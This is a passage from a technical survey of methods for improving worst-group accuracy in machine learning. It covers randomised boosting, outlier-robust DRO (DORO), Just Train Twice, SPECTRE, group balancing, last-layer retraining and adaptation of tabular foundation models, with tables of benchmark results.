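In their experiments, training against changes in category proportions lowered worst-case error under those changes in eleven of the twelve comparisons with ERM. On letter recognition with shifting class proportions, worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The exception was satellite images with shifting class proportions, where there was no gain. This training requires the group labels that tail weighting was meant to make unnecessary.

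### Drawing a classifier at random

Zhai and colleagues train several classifiers without group labels and pick one at random for each prediction. An example's loss is then the probability that it is misclassified, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1, so the tail of the loss can differ from its average.

Zhai and colleagues consider five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every example. Any one of them used alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. Picking one at random for each prediction makes the probability of a mistake 0.2 on half of the examples and zero on the rest, so CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%. They prove more generally that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average accuracy.

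But a deterministic majority vote of these five classifiers would be right on every example. The illustration shows that a random draw can beat one of the classifiers, not that it beats the best use of all five. A draw has an advantage only on examples that most of the classifiers get wrong, because a vote always fails on those.

To find suitable classifiers, Zhai and colleagues adapt boosting, a method that trains models in sequence and shifts weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong:

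1. Give all examples equal weight.
2. Train a classifier on the weighted data and record its mistakes.
3. Find new weights, none above 1/(αn), for which even the best classifier so far has as high an error as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough classifiers.
5. Choose the probability of drawing each classifier so that the CVaR of the mistake probabilities on validation data is as low as possible.

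Steps 3 and 5 are two forms of the same problem. On the same data, the error found in step 3 equals the lowest CVaR that any mixture of the existing classifiers can reach. The next classifier therefore has to have low error under the weights from step 3.

α-AdaLPBoost, a version that needs less computation, replaces step 3 with weights proportional to exp(η × number of past mistakes). This is similar to the group DRO update, but applied to examples. The weights do not depend on α, so a developer can change α later by repeating only step 5. If each of T classifiers has a weighted error of at most g, then a classifier picked uniformly at random from them misclassifies any given training example with probability at most g + √(log n/(2T)). By this bound, about 540 classifiers are enough to come within 0.1 of g on 50,000 examples.

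Zhai and colleagues tested the version that needs less computation, using 50 or 100 classifiers, on criminal-recidivism records, CelebA hair colour and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all four datasets, the method's test CVaR for small α was much lower than that of a single ERM model. For large α, the method put nearly all the probability on the first classifier, which was trained with ERM, and matched ERM. On the CIFAR datasets, improvement slowed after about 30 classifiers. Training that many took three to six times as long as ERM.

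They compared the mixture with a single ERM model and not with a random draw among several, so the results do not separate the benefit of boosting from that of randomness. They also did not report worst-group accuracy, and they acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss. A group's error under a random draw is the average of its error rates across the classifiers. If one classifier misclassifies half of one group and another misclassifies half of a second group, an even draw lowers the worst-group error from 50% to 25%. If all the classifiers fail on the same group, a random draw does not reduce that group's error.

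Whether a random draw helps a badly served person depends on how often that person uses the system. Someone who dictates messages every day would notice if a recogniser that had always misheard a word began mishearing it only a fifth of the time. An applicant for a single loan gets one draw, and if it wrongly refuses them, it doesn't help that another draw would have approved the loan. If average accuracy stays the same, the system makes as many mistakes as before but spreads them differently, so some people whom the old model always served correctly now face a risk of error. Zhai and colleagues warn that people who can try again can also exploit the randomness, for instance by applying for a credit card until a draw approves it.

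## Whether the highest losses mark a neglected group or bad data

Weighting examples by their losses helps a neglected group only if that group produces many of the highest losses. Wrong labels and corrupted inputs also produce high losses, as do ambiguous cases, where the input does not determine the label and even the best model is often wrong. Researchers call examples that do not belong to the population of interest outliers, and they usually count wrong labels among them.

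### How much of the tail bad data can fill

Suppose a fraction r of the examples is mislabeled, and these examples have the highest losses in the dataset. CVaR at tail fraction α then gives them a share min(1, r/α) of the weight. If 1% of the examples are mislabeled, they get a fifth of the weight at α = 5% and all of it at α = 1%.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples has 100 mislabeled examples and another 100 from a minority group, half of which the model gets wrong. A 5% tail contains 500 examples, so it can include the 100 mislabeled examples, the minority group's 50 errors and 350 other hard cases. A 1% tail contains only 100, so if the mislabeled examples have the highest losses, the minority group gets no weight.

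Mislabelled examples can make up more of the highest losses as the model improves. A model that gives the true label a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.01 on a correctly labelled example and 4.6 on a mislabelled one. Minority examples drop out of the highest losses once the model learns them, but mislabelled examples stay there until the model memorises their wrong labels.

These shares are upper limits. In Wang and colleagues' smile-recognition task, for example, CVaR gave mislabeled examples only about twice their normal share of the weight. Penalties on the weights offer partial protection.

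### A test on criminal records

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) argue in *DORO* that outliers explain why DRO often does badly on real data. They trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The groups were white people, people of other races, men and women. CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Yet the DRO losses fell steadily, so the optimisation itself seemed to work.

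To test their explanation, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. Both DRO methods then became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became much worse and less stable again, while ERM changed only slightly.

The results with flipped labels are good evidence that label noise can cause the instability. The removal experiment is harder to interpret because ERM gets about 31% of the test cases wrong on this task, so many people with correct records must also have had high losses. Removing a fifth of the data probably removed many correct but unpredictable records along with any incorrect ones.

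### Discarding losses before weighting the rest

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes that the training data are a mixture (1 − ε)P + εP̃, where P is the clean distribution and P̃ can be anything. The user chooses ε, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and sort its losses.
2. Discard the highest fraction ε of them.
3. Compute CVaR or the chi-squared risk on the rest.
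4. Take a gradient step that lowers this risk.

For the five losses used earlier (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4), CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1.40. With ε = 0.2, DORO discards the loss of 2.4 and averages the worst half of the other four, which gives 0.65. The weights are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Because the largest loss gets less weight than smaller ones, the objective is no longer a spectral risk and may not be convex even if every loss is. A discarded example can count again once its loss is no longer among the highest.

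Zhai and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of the DORO risk has nearly the lowest possible CVaR on the clean data. The excess is at most proportional to

σ ε^(1 − 1/(2k)),

where σ is the 2k-th root of the clean average of the loss raised to the power 2k. For k = 1, σ is the root-mean-square loss and the bound shrinks with √ε. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, restate the result with a constant of 4/α. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this allows an excess of 4σ. But CVaR at α can never exceed σ/√α, which is 3.2σ here, so the theorem adds nothing in this case. For k = 1, it improves on that limit only if ε is below α/16.

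### Why the losses cannot settle the question

Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Their proof uses two models and a small set of examples that may be bad data. Suppose model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training data and zero on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on every example. The table gives each model's CVaR on the clean data at α = 0.1.

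| What the 1% are | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hard cases | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Bad data | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The training data are identical in both cases, so ordinary CVaR training chooses B both times and DORO with ε = 0.01 chooses A both times. Each method is therefore right in only one case. To do better, a developer needs information beyond the losses, such as a check of the labels.

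### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA hair colour and CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. They used 16 overlapping groups for each of the two larger datasets, and chose the α and ε that gave the best worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

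| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% ± 0.2 | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2% ± 0.3 | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% ± 0.1 | 72.2% ± 3.1 | 68.0% ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3% ± 0.6 | 67.8% ± 3.2 | 65.6% ± 1.5 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2% ± 0.1 | 68.3% ± 1.8 | 67.2% ± 2.5 |

DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the corresponding DRO method in every comparison, although several of the differences are within the margins of error. It beat ERM by less than half a percentage point on COMPAS and by about 3 points on CivilComments.

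On CelebA, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points over ERM without discarding any examples. This does not fit the claim that ordinary DRO performs poorly, at least for the worst group. Average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%, but CVaR with DORO recovered most of that drop, reaching 92.9%.

DORO also made training steadier than CVaR alone. In a CelebA comparison with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the standard deviation of average accuracy from one pass to the next was 11.5 percentage points for CVaR, 4.0 with DORO, and 0.7 for ERM. Worst-group accuracy still fluctuated by 16.8 points with DORO, about twice as much as with ERM.

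### Discarding the minority

The smallest group in CelebA is the 1,387 blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training data. With ε = 0.005, DORO can discard about 814 pictures at a time, equal to 59% of this group. With ε = 0.01, it can discard about 1,628, more than the whole group. A batch of 400 pictures contains 3.4 blond men on average, and DORO discards two pictures from it at the smaller ε and four at the larger.

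When Zhai and colleagues varied ε with α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and then fell. They conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, but the same peak could arise if a larger ε discards too many blond men. They do not report which pictures their method discarded.

Discarding more examples than the smallest group contains does not always hurt worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, CVaR with DORO used a discard fraction of ε = 0.01, or about 2,690 comments, while the smallest group had 1,003. Worst-group accuracy was still about four points higher than with CVaR alone.

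The choice of α also weakens the theoretical guarantee. On CelebA, CVaR's bound on group losses covers blond men, the group whose accuracy the method is supposed to improve, only if α is no larger than about 0.008. The best results came from values between 0.1 and 0.25, which are too large for the bound to cover that group.

### Outliers with ordinary losses

Some bad data do not have high losses. Li and colleagues show this with mean estimation, where the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a data point. At α = 1, CVaR is the plain average, so DORO discards the highest losses and averages the rest.

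Suppose the clean points have 10,000 coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all of them lie about 100 units from the origin. An adversary replaces 10% of the data with copies of one point, also 100 units from the origin. The average of the data is now about 10 units from the true mean, in the direction of the outliers. If the loss is the squared distance from this average, each outlier has a loss of about 90² = 8,100, while clean points have losses of about 10,100. DORO discards the 10% of points with the highest losses, all of which are clean. The outliers then make up a ninth of the remaining data, and the estimate moves to about 11 units from the true mean.

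A better optimiser would not prevent the failure in this example, because the DORO risk, which is the average of the kept losses, is lower at the wrong estimate (about 9,850) than at the true mean (about 9,970). Li and colleagues instead present it as a failure of the training algorithm, for which Zhai and colleagues give no proof of convergence. The example is consistent with the theorem, because the losses are so large that the theorem's bound exceeds 12,000.

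Li and colleagues treat contamination of the training data and shifts in the test data as separate problems. For the shift, they use an adversary that moves the inputs by up to an average distance ρ instead of reweighting examples. For linear models with a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ, the worst case is then

average loss + ρζ‖w‖,

which puts no extra weight on high losses. For the contamination, they use an estimator that looks for directions in which the data vary unusually much and reduces the weight of extreme points there. In the example above, the variance is about 900 in the direction of the outliers and about 1 in every other direction, so the estimator would find them.

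The algorithm's worst-case loss on the clean distribution exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times σζ√ε‖w*‖, where w* is the best set of parameters and σ limits the spread of the clean inputs in any direction. With d input features, it needs on the order of (d log d)/ε examples. It runs in polynomial time, whereas the guarantee for DORO assumes that the exact minimiser is already known.

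The guarantee applies only to linear models and to small changes in the inputs, not to a rise in a minority's share. The estimator would also treat a real minority clustered far from everyone else as contamination. The theorem would still hold, because the error it permits grows with the spread of the clean data, but it does not guarantee low error on that minority.

### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

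*Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes a simpler way to find neglected examples. It trains a first model by ERM with regularisation, then trains a second model on all the data, with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. The weights change only once, which avoids the instability of updating them throughout training.

The method relies on the first model misclassifying mainly minority examples. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that if the first model fits all the training data, it leaves no mistakes to upweight. If it is well regularised, its predictions will also disagree with many wrong labels, and those examples will be upweighted too. In the earlier dataset of 10,000, suppose its mistakes include the 100 wrong labels and 50 minority examples, and the second model counts each of these 20 times. The minority's mistakes then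 get 7.8% of the weight and the wrong labels 15.6%, both much more than before. Because each mistake gets the same extra weight, a single extreme loss at least can't dominate.

The developer must choose how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its mistakes. *Just Train Twice* assumes that the training examples have no group labels, but that a much smaller validation set may have them. The developer can use those labels to compare several settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. Without any group labels, it is hard to tell whether the first model's mistakes include examples from the neglected group.

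### How much validation labels matter

Zhai and colleagues measured how much DORO and the other methods depend on such labels. They saved a model after every pass over CelebA and compared rules for choosing which one to keep. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. All four DRO methods used α = 0.2.

| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by lowest CVaR |
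|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% |

Only the first rule needs group labels. Under that rule, worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher for CVaR with DORO than for ERM. Under the other rules, ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy of all five methods. Even then, CVaR with DORO benefited indirectly from group labels, because its settings (α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005) had been tuned for worst-group accuracy.

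A method can therefore train without group labels and still depend on them to succeed. Zhai and colleagues conclude from the theorem of Hu and colleagues that no selection rule without group information can be provably better than choosing the highest average accuracy. For any such rule, there are possible groups on which it does no better. A developer who has validation labels could also use some of them in training, which helped considerably in Ghosal and Li's comparisons.

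### Limiting the worst-case distribution

*Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPECTRE, a method that uses no group labels for training or tuning. The "spectral" in its full name refers to Fourier frequencies, and the method does not sort losses or minimise a spectral risk.

SPECTRE first turns each input x into features of the form cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), kept separately for each class, where the frequencies ω are random. High frequencies make the features change quickly with the input, which allows more detailed decision boundaries. The adversary may then choose any distribution p, including one with examples that are not in the training data, as long as every feature Φⱼ satisfies

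|average of Φⱼ under p − average of Φⱼ in the training data| ≤ λ₀ sⱼ/√N.

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature and N is the number of training examples. The classifier minimises its highest expected error rate over these distributions, so it needs no surrogate loss and avoids the steeper loss that reweighting can amount to. Because the features are bounded, one corrupted example can move their averages only by an amount of order 1/N, however badly the model fits it.

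In a simulated dataset with a 10% minority, low frequencies limited the decision boundary to the feature that mattered for the majority. Higher frequencies let the classifier use the second feature, which the minority also needed, but very high frequencies made it fit noise. SPECTRE tunes the frequency scale and then λ₀ on validation data, using overall accuracy, worst-class error, or a combination of the two.

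The main experiments used 2018 census survey data to predict employment and whether income exceeded $50,000, with 20 US states for each task. Groups were based on race, or on race and gender together. Barrainkua and colleagues report that SPECTRE's largest gains over XGBoost for the most vulnerable groups were 20–40%, with an overall accuracy loss of at most 1–4%. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had the highest overall accuracy.

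SPECTRE also had the highest average worst-group accuracy across states, with the least variation. The competitors included the chi-squared DRO of Hashimoto and colleagues and group DRO, which had access to the group labels. The worst-group accuracy of such reweighting methods fell sharply in some states. Barrainkua and colleagues attribute this to an emphasis on outliers, but SPECTRE differs from these methods in its features, loss and adversary, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The neural networks also trained for 1,000 passes, by which point reweighting may have lost some of its effect.

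SPECTRE can bound a group's error on new data, but only if the true distribution satisfies all the constraints. Calculating the bound also requires group labels for some of the data. Barrainkua and colleagues tuned λ₀ between 0.01 and 1, so the limit on each feature was at most one standard error. A sample average misses the true average by more than one standard error about a third of the time, so with many features, the true distribution probably violates at least one constraint.

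### Inspecting the examples with the most weight

To check what the weights emphasise, a developer can draw about 200 training examples, each with a probability equal to its current weight, and have people check their labels and record their groups. The fraction with wrong labels estimates the share of the total weight on mislabelled examples. If that fraction is 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. A second sample, drawn with equal probabilities, estimates how common wrong labels and each group are in the data as a whole.

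If mislabeled examples receive much of the weight, correcting their labels is safer than discarding high-loss examples, because it keeps any minority-group examples among them. If annotators disagree about many of the high-loss examples, those examples may be ambiguous, and extra weight will not make them predictable. If a group with 1% of the data gets only about 1% of the weight, the method does little more for that group than ERM would.

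The weights change as the model learns, so the check is worth repeating at several points in training. The examples that DORO discards need the same check. Wrong labels may also cluster in the neglected group, for example if annotators often misjudge comments written in an unfamiliar dialect. In that case the highest losses mark both a neglected group and bad data, and discarding those examples would remove the evidence of the problem.

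## Whether adaptive weights beat balanced data and last-layer retraining

A developer who knows each example's group can sample every group equally often, discard surplus examples from the large groups, or retrain only the last layer of an ordinary model on balanced data. None of these methods requires tracking the losses, as adaptive weights do. Because many methods beat ERM, it is more useful to compare adaptive weights with these simpler options, with researchers tuning all of them equally carefully.

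### Equal sampling and discarded data

Idrissi and colleagues tested four ways of balancing the training data. Class-balanced sampling draws examples from every class equally often during training, and group-balanced sampling does the same for groups. Class subsampling and group subsampling instead discard random examples before training until every class or every group is the size of the smallest one. None of the four adds a setting that needs tuning.

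Class balancing needs no group labels, but it may do little for a small group. In CelebA, class-balanced sampling raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to only 2.9%, because only 6% of the blond people it draws are men. Group-balanced sampling raises the share to 25%.

Group subsampling has the same effect on the proportions but throws away most of the data. It keeps 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA pictures and 9,126 of the 206,175 MultiNLI sentence pairs.

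Discarding so much data can still help a model that fits its training data perfectly, as it did for the large CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance group sizes can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

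A one-dimensional example shows how unequal group sizes shift the maximum-margin boundary. Suppose the centres of two classes are 20 units apart, and each example's distance from its own centre towards the other is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. The largest distance averages 7.5 among 1,000 examples of one class and 2.9 among 10 examples of the other. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between these two extreme examples, which is about 2.3 units from the midpoint between the centres, towards the small class. Errors on the small class are then about ten times as common as with a boundary at the midpoint. Giving the small class more weight does not move the boundary, because the extreme examples stay where they are. Cutting the large class to 10 examples puts the boundary at the midpoint on average.

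Sampling and discarding are more alike when training stops early. After k random draws from N examples, the expected number of different examples that the model has seen is

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ).

One pass over CelebA with group-balanced sampling uses only about 44% of the non-blond pictures, but uses each picture of a blond man about 29 times. Stopping early therefore amounts to subsampling the majority, as Idrissi and colleagues point out.

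### A comparison with equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues compared these baselines with ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice on the three standard test beds and CivilComments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset and ran each combination five times. For every method, they chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

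| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
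| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO and group-balanced sampling both average 81.3%, and group subsampling averages 82.2%. The three methods that use group labels differ significantly only on MultiNLI.

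MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs and is practically the same as ERM. Yet its worst-group accuracy is 2.7 percentage points lower, so tuning and random variation can evidently produce gaps of that size between nearly identical methods. Group DRO's lead of 8.4 points over the best balanced method on MultiNLI is much larger, and it agrees with the earlier results of Sagawa and colleagues. Its lead of 1.3 points on CelebA and its deficits of about 2 points on Waterbirds and CivilComments are smaller than that gap, so they could be due to tuning or random variation.

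The standard deviations in the table don't include uncertainty from the choice of test examples, because every run uses the same ones. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 86% on them has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO performs best on MultiNLI because the misleading feature there is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn other features to classify the rest. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but it either discards most of the data or, when training stops early, leaves much of it unseen. Group DRO can instead raise a group's weight by only as much as its loss requires. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, adaptive weights may be worth their extra complexity when the misleading feature is mild.

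Class subsampling was the only balanced method that did worse than ERM on average. It discards examples without regard to group, so it can lose much of a rare group. In Waterbirds, for example, landbirds are the larger class, and cutting them to match the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### How the choice of settings affects the ranking

The results above depend on group labels in the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In another test, they kept the labels but considered only models trained with weak regularisation and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

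| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Group subsampling overtakes group DRO in both cases. With weak regularisation, it loses only 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group-balanced sampling. This fits the theory that weights lose their influence as a model comes to fit all its data, whereas subsampling permanently removes examples from training.

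Changing the selection rule lowered every method's score by at least 10 points, more than most of the methods differed from each other. A developer with group labels for training can set some aside for validation, so the middle column matters most for methods that train without group labels. Developers who have no group labels for validation can instead select models by worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues found surprisingly effective.

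Good settings are also easier to find for some methods than for others. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.3% to 52.6% between the best and fifth-best runs of class-balanced sampling, but only from 71.8% to 70.2% for group subsampling. Group subsampling was also the fastest method, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying it first.

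They conclude that if a few hundred or a few thousand balanced examples are enough to match the best methods, then either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier network turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds these up with fixed weights to score each class. If the features already describe both the bird and the background, a model that relies too much on the background may need only a new last layer.

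Suppose a picture's score in favour of the correct label is a + b when the background agrees with the bird and a − b when it does not. Here a is the contribution of the bird and b that of the background. With a = 2 and b = 3, the model is right about waterbirds on water, with a score of 5, but wrong about waterbirds on land, with a score of −1. If backgrounds agree with birds in 95% of the training pictures, the average loss is

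0.95 ℓ(a + b) + 0.05 ℓ(a − b).

For cross-entropy, where ℓ falls as the score rises, this average falls when b increases from zero, so ERM uses the background. When the groups are equal in size, the average becomes

½ ℓ(a + b) + ½ ℓ(a − b).

Because ℓ is convex, this is at least ℓ(a) for every b. The best choice for any a is b = 0, so the retrained layer does not use the background, and no one has to identify which features describe it.

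Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this method deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data.
2. Use it to compute the features of a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a regularised logistic regression to these features and use it as the new last layer.

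Kirichenko and colleagues found that last-layer retraining worked considerably less well on the original training data than on held-out data. A likely reason is that a network that has memorised its training examples produces features that already separate them by class, even for examples with misleading backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether ERM learns about the bird at all by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then tested the networks on pictures with ordinary backgrounds and with plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

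| Training pictures where background matches bird | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The correlation greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary backgrounds but hardly affected it on grey ones. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds on grey. On ordinary pictures, the class scores were roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the example above.

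These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. A second experiment used networks without this pre-training. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half: another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. The bottom half always determined the label. When the top half also matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy with digits or clothing in the bottom half, but not with cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, retraining gave close to the best possible accuracy for all three.

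Kirichenko and colleagues report that last-layer retraining can match or outperform the best methods on benchmarks with spurious correlations. It needs group labels only for a small held-out set, and most competing methods already use such a set for tuning. Group DRO's adaptive weights therefore seem unnecessary on these benchmarks when the features are good enough.

Last-layer retraining has had less encouraging results on medical data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer can only reuse features the model has already learned, so if every feature that responds to a disease also responds to some marking on the scan, no set of last-layer weights can separate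 the two.

### Pre-trained models for tables

The most direct recent test comes from tabular foundation models, which make predictions for rows in a table. A model such as TabPFN is pre-trained on many synthetic tables. To classify a new row, it takes the labelled training rows as context and predicts the label in one step, without updating its parameters. It gives each context row a share of its attention, and the predicted probability of a class is the total attention on rows with that label.

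*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) shows how TabPFN can fail on small groups. Its simulated data had two majority groups of 45% each and two minority groups of 5% each. For half of the minority rows, TabPFN placed 23% or less of its attention on context rows from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was about 31%, although average accuracy over the four groups was about 66%.

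Their method, DR-TFM, leaves the features alone and changes how the model uses them, much like last-layer retraining. If u is the list of numbers that represents the new row and kᵢ represents context row i, the attention on row i is proportional to

exp(kᵢ · (u ⊙ s(u))),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry and s is a small network that rescales the entries of u. DR-TFM trains only this network, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In the main version, training works as follows:

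1. Compute the model's features for all the training rows.
2. Within each class, sort the rows into clusters with similar features, and treat each cluster as a group.
3. Split the rows into a context set and a set for measuring losses.
4. Train s with group DRO on the estimated groups, including the allowance for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues proposed.
5. Keep the version with the highest validation accuracy on the worst estimated group.

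In the simulation, this raised the median share of attention that minority rows gave to their own group from 23% to 56%.

Kim and colleagues then tested the method on five datasets: income in census records, subscriptions to bank deposits, credit card defaults, online purchases and the length of taxi rides. They defined the true groups by combining the label with one recorded attribute at a time, such as sex, and averaged the worst-group accuracy over the attributes. They ran a second set of tests on census income data from three US states. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over datasets and three runs.

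| Method | True group labels in training | Five datasets | Income, same state | Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | No | 47.9% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | No | 48.0% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN, class-balanced fine-tuning | No | 48.4% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| DR-TFM, estimated groups | No | 72.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Group-balanced context | Yes | 72.0% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
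| Group DRO, network trained from scratch | Yes | 71.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| DR-TFM, true groups | Yes | 73.7% | 77.2% | 76.9% |

On the five datasets, DR-TFM without group labels had a worst-group accuracy almost 25 points higher than TabPFN's. It also beat class-balanced fine-tuning by 24 points, but that comparison was not quite equal because the class-balanced version kept the standard settings for ordinary fine-tuning, while DR-TFM's stopping point was based on accuracy on the worst estimated group.

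The comparison with balanced data is much closer. A group-balanced context gives a pre-trained model, TabICL, labelled rows with equal numbers from each group, and involves no training. DR-TFM, with the same kind of group information, beat this by 1.7 points on the five datasets and by about one point on the income data. Results for a single dataset typically varied by about one point between runs. The lead on the five datasets comes from bank deposits and credit card defaults, while the balanced context did better on online purchases. The two methods also use different pre-trained models, so the difference may not be due to the adaptive weights.

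DR-TFM can also work without group labels, but less reliably. On the income data, the version with estimated groups was 6 to 9 points behind the version with true groups. In Massachusetts, it lowered TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%. Worst-group accuracy on the five datasets also fell from 72.6% with two clusters per class, the number an automatic criterion chose on every dataset, to 61.4% with eight. Kim and colleagues did not test equal fixed weights on the same clusters, so the gain may come mostly from finding useful groups rather than from adapting the weights.

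Changing the objective mattered far more than choosing which parameters to train. When Kim and colleagues used average loss, worst-group accuracy was 45% to 49%, whether they trained the small scaling network, the whole model or some other part. With group DRO on the estimated groups, it was 67% to 73%. Training the scaling network worked best and took 24 seconds per result, compared with 247 for the whole model. The method also raised worst-group accuracy by 15 to 22 points in four other tabular models.

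Kim and colleagues report average accuracy with each group weighted equally, which rose from 73.8% to 79.3% on the five datasets. Overall accuracy could still have fallen, because the majority groups count for more in data with the natural proportions.

### Weighting single rows in the same model

Kim and colleagues also trained the scaling network with a chi-squared risk over single rows, the kind of label-free risk that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed. A parameter α controls how far the weights may move from uniform, and α = 1 gives the average loss. The third column follows from their definition of the limit.

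| α | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Smallest permitted effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | 100% of n |
| 0.6 | 47.2% | 53% of n |
| 0.4 | 37.8% | 18% of n |
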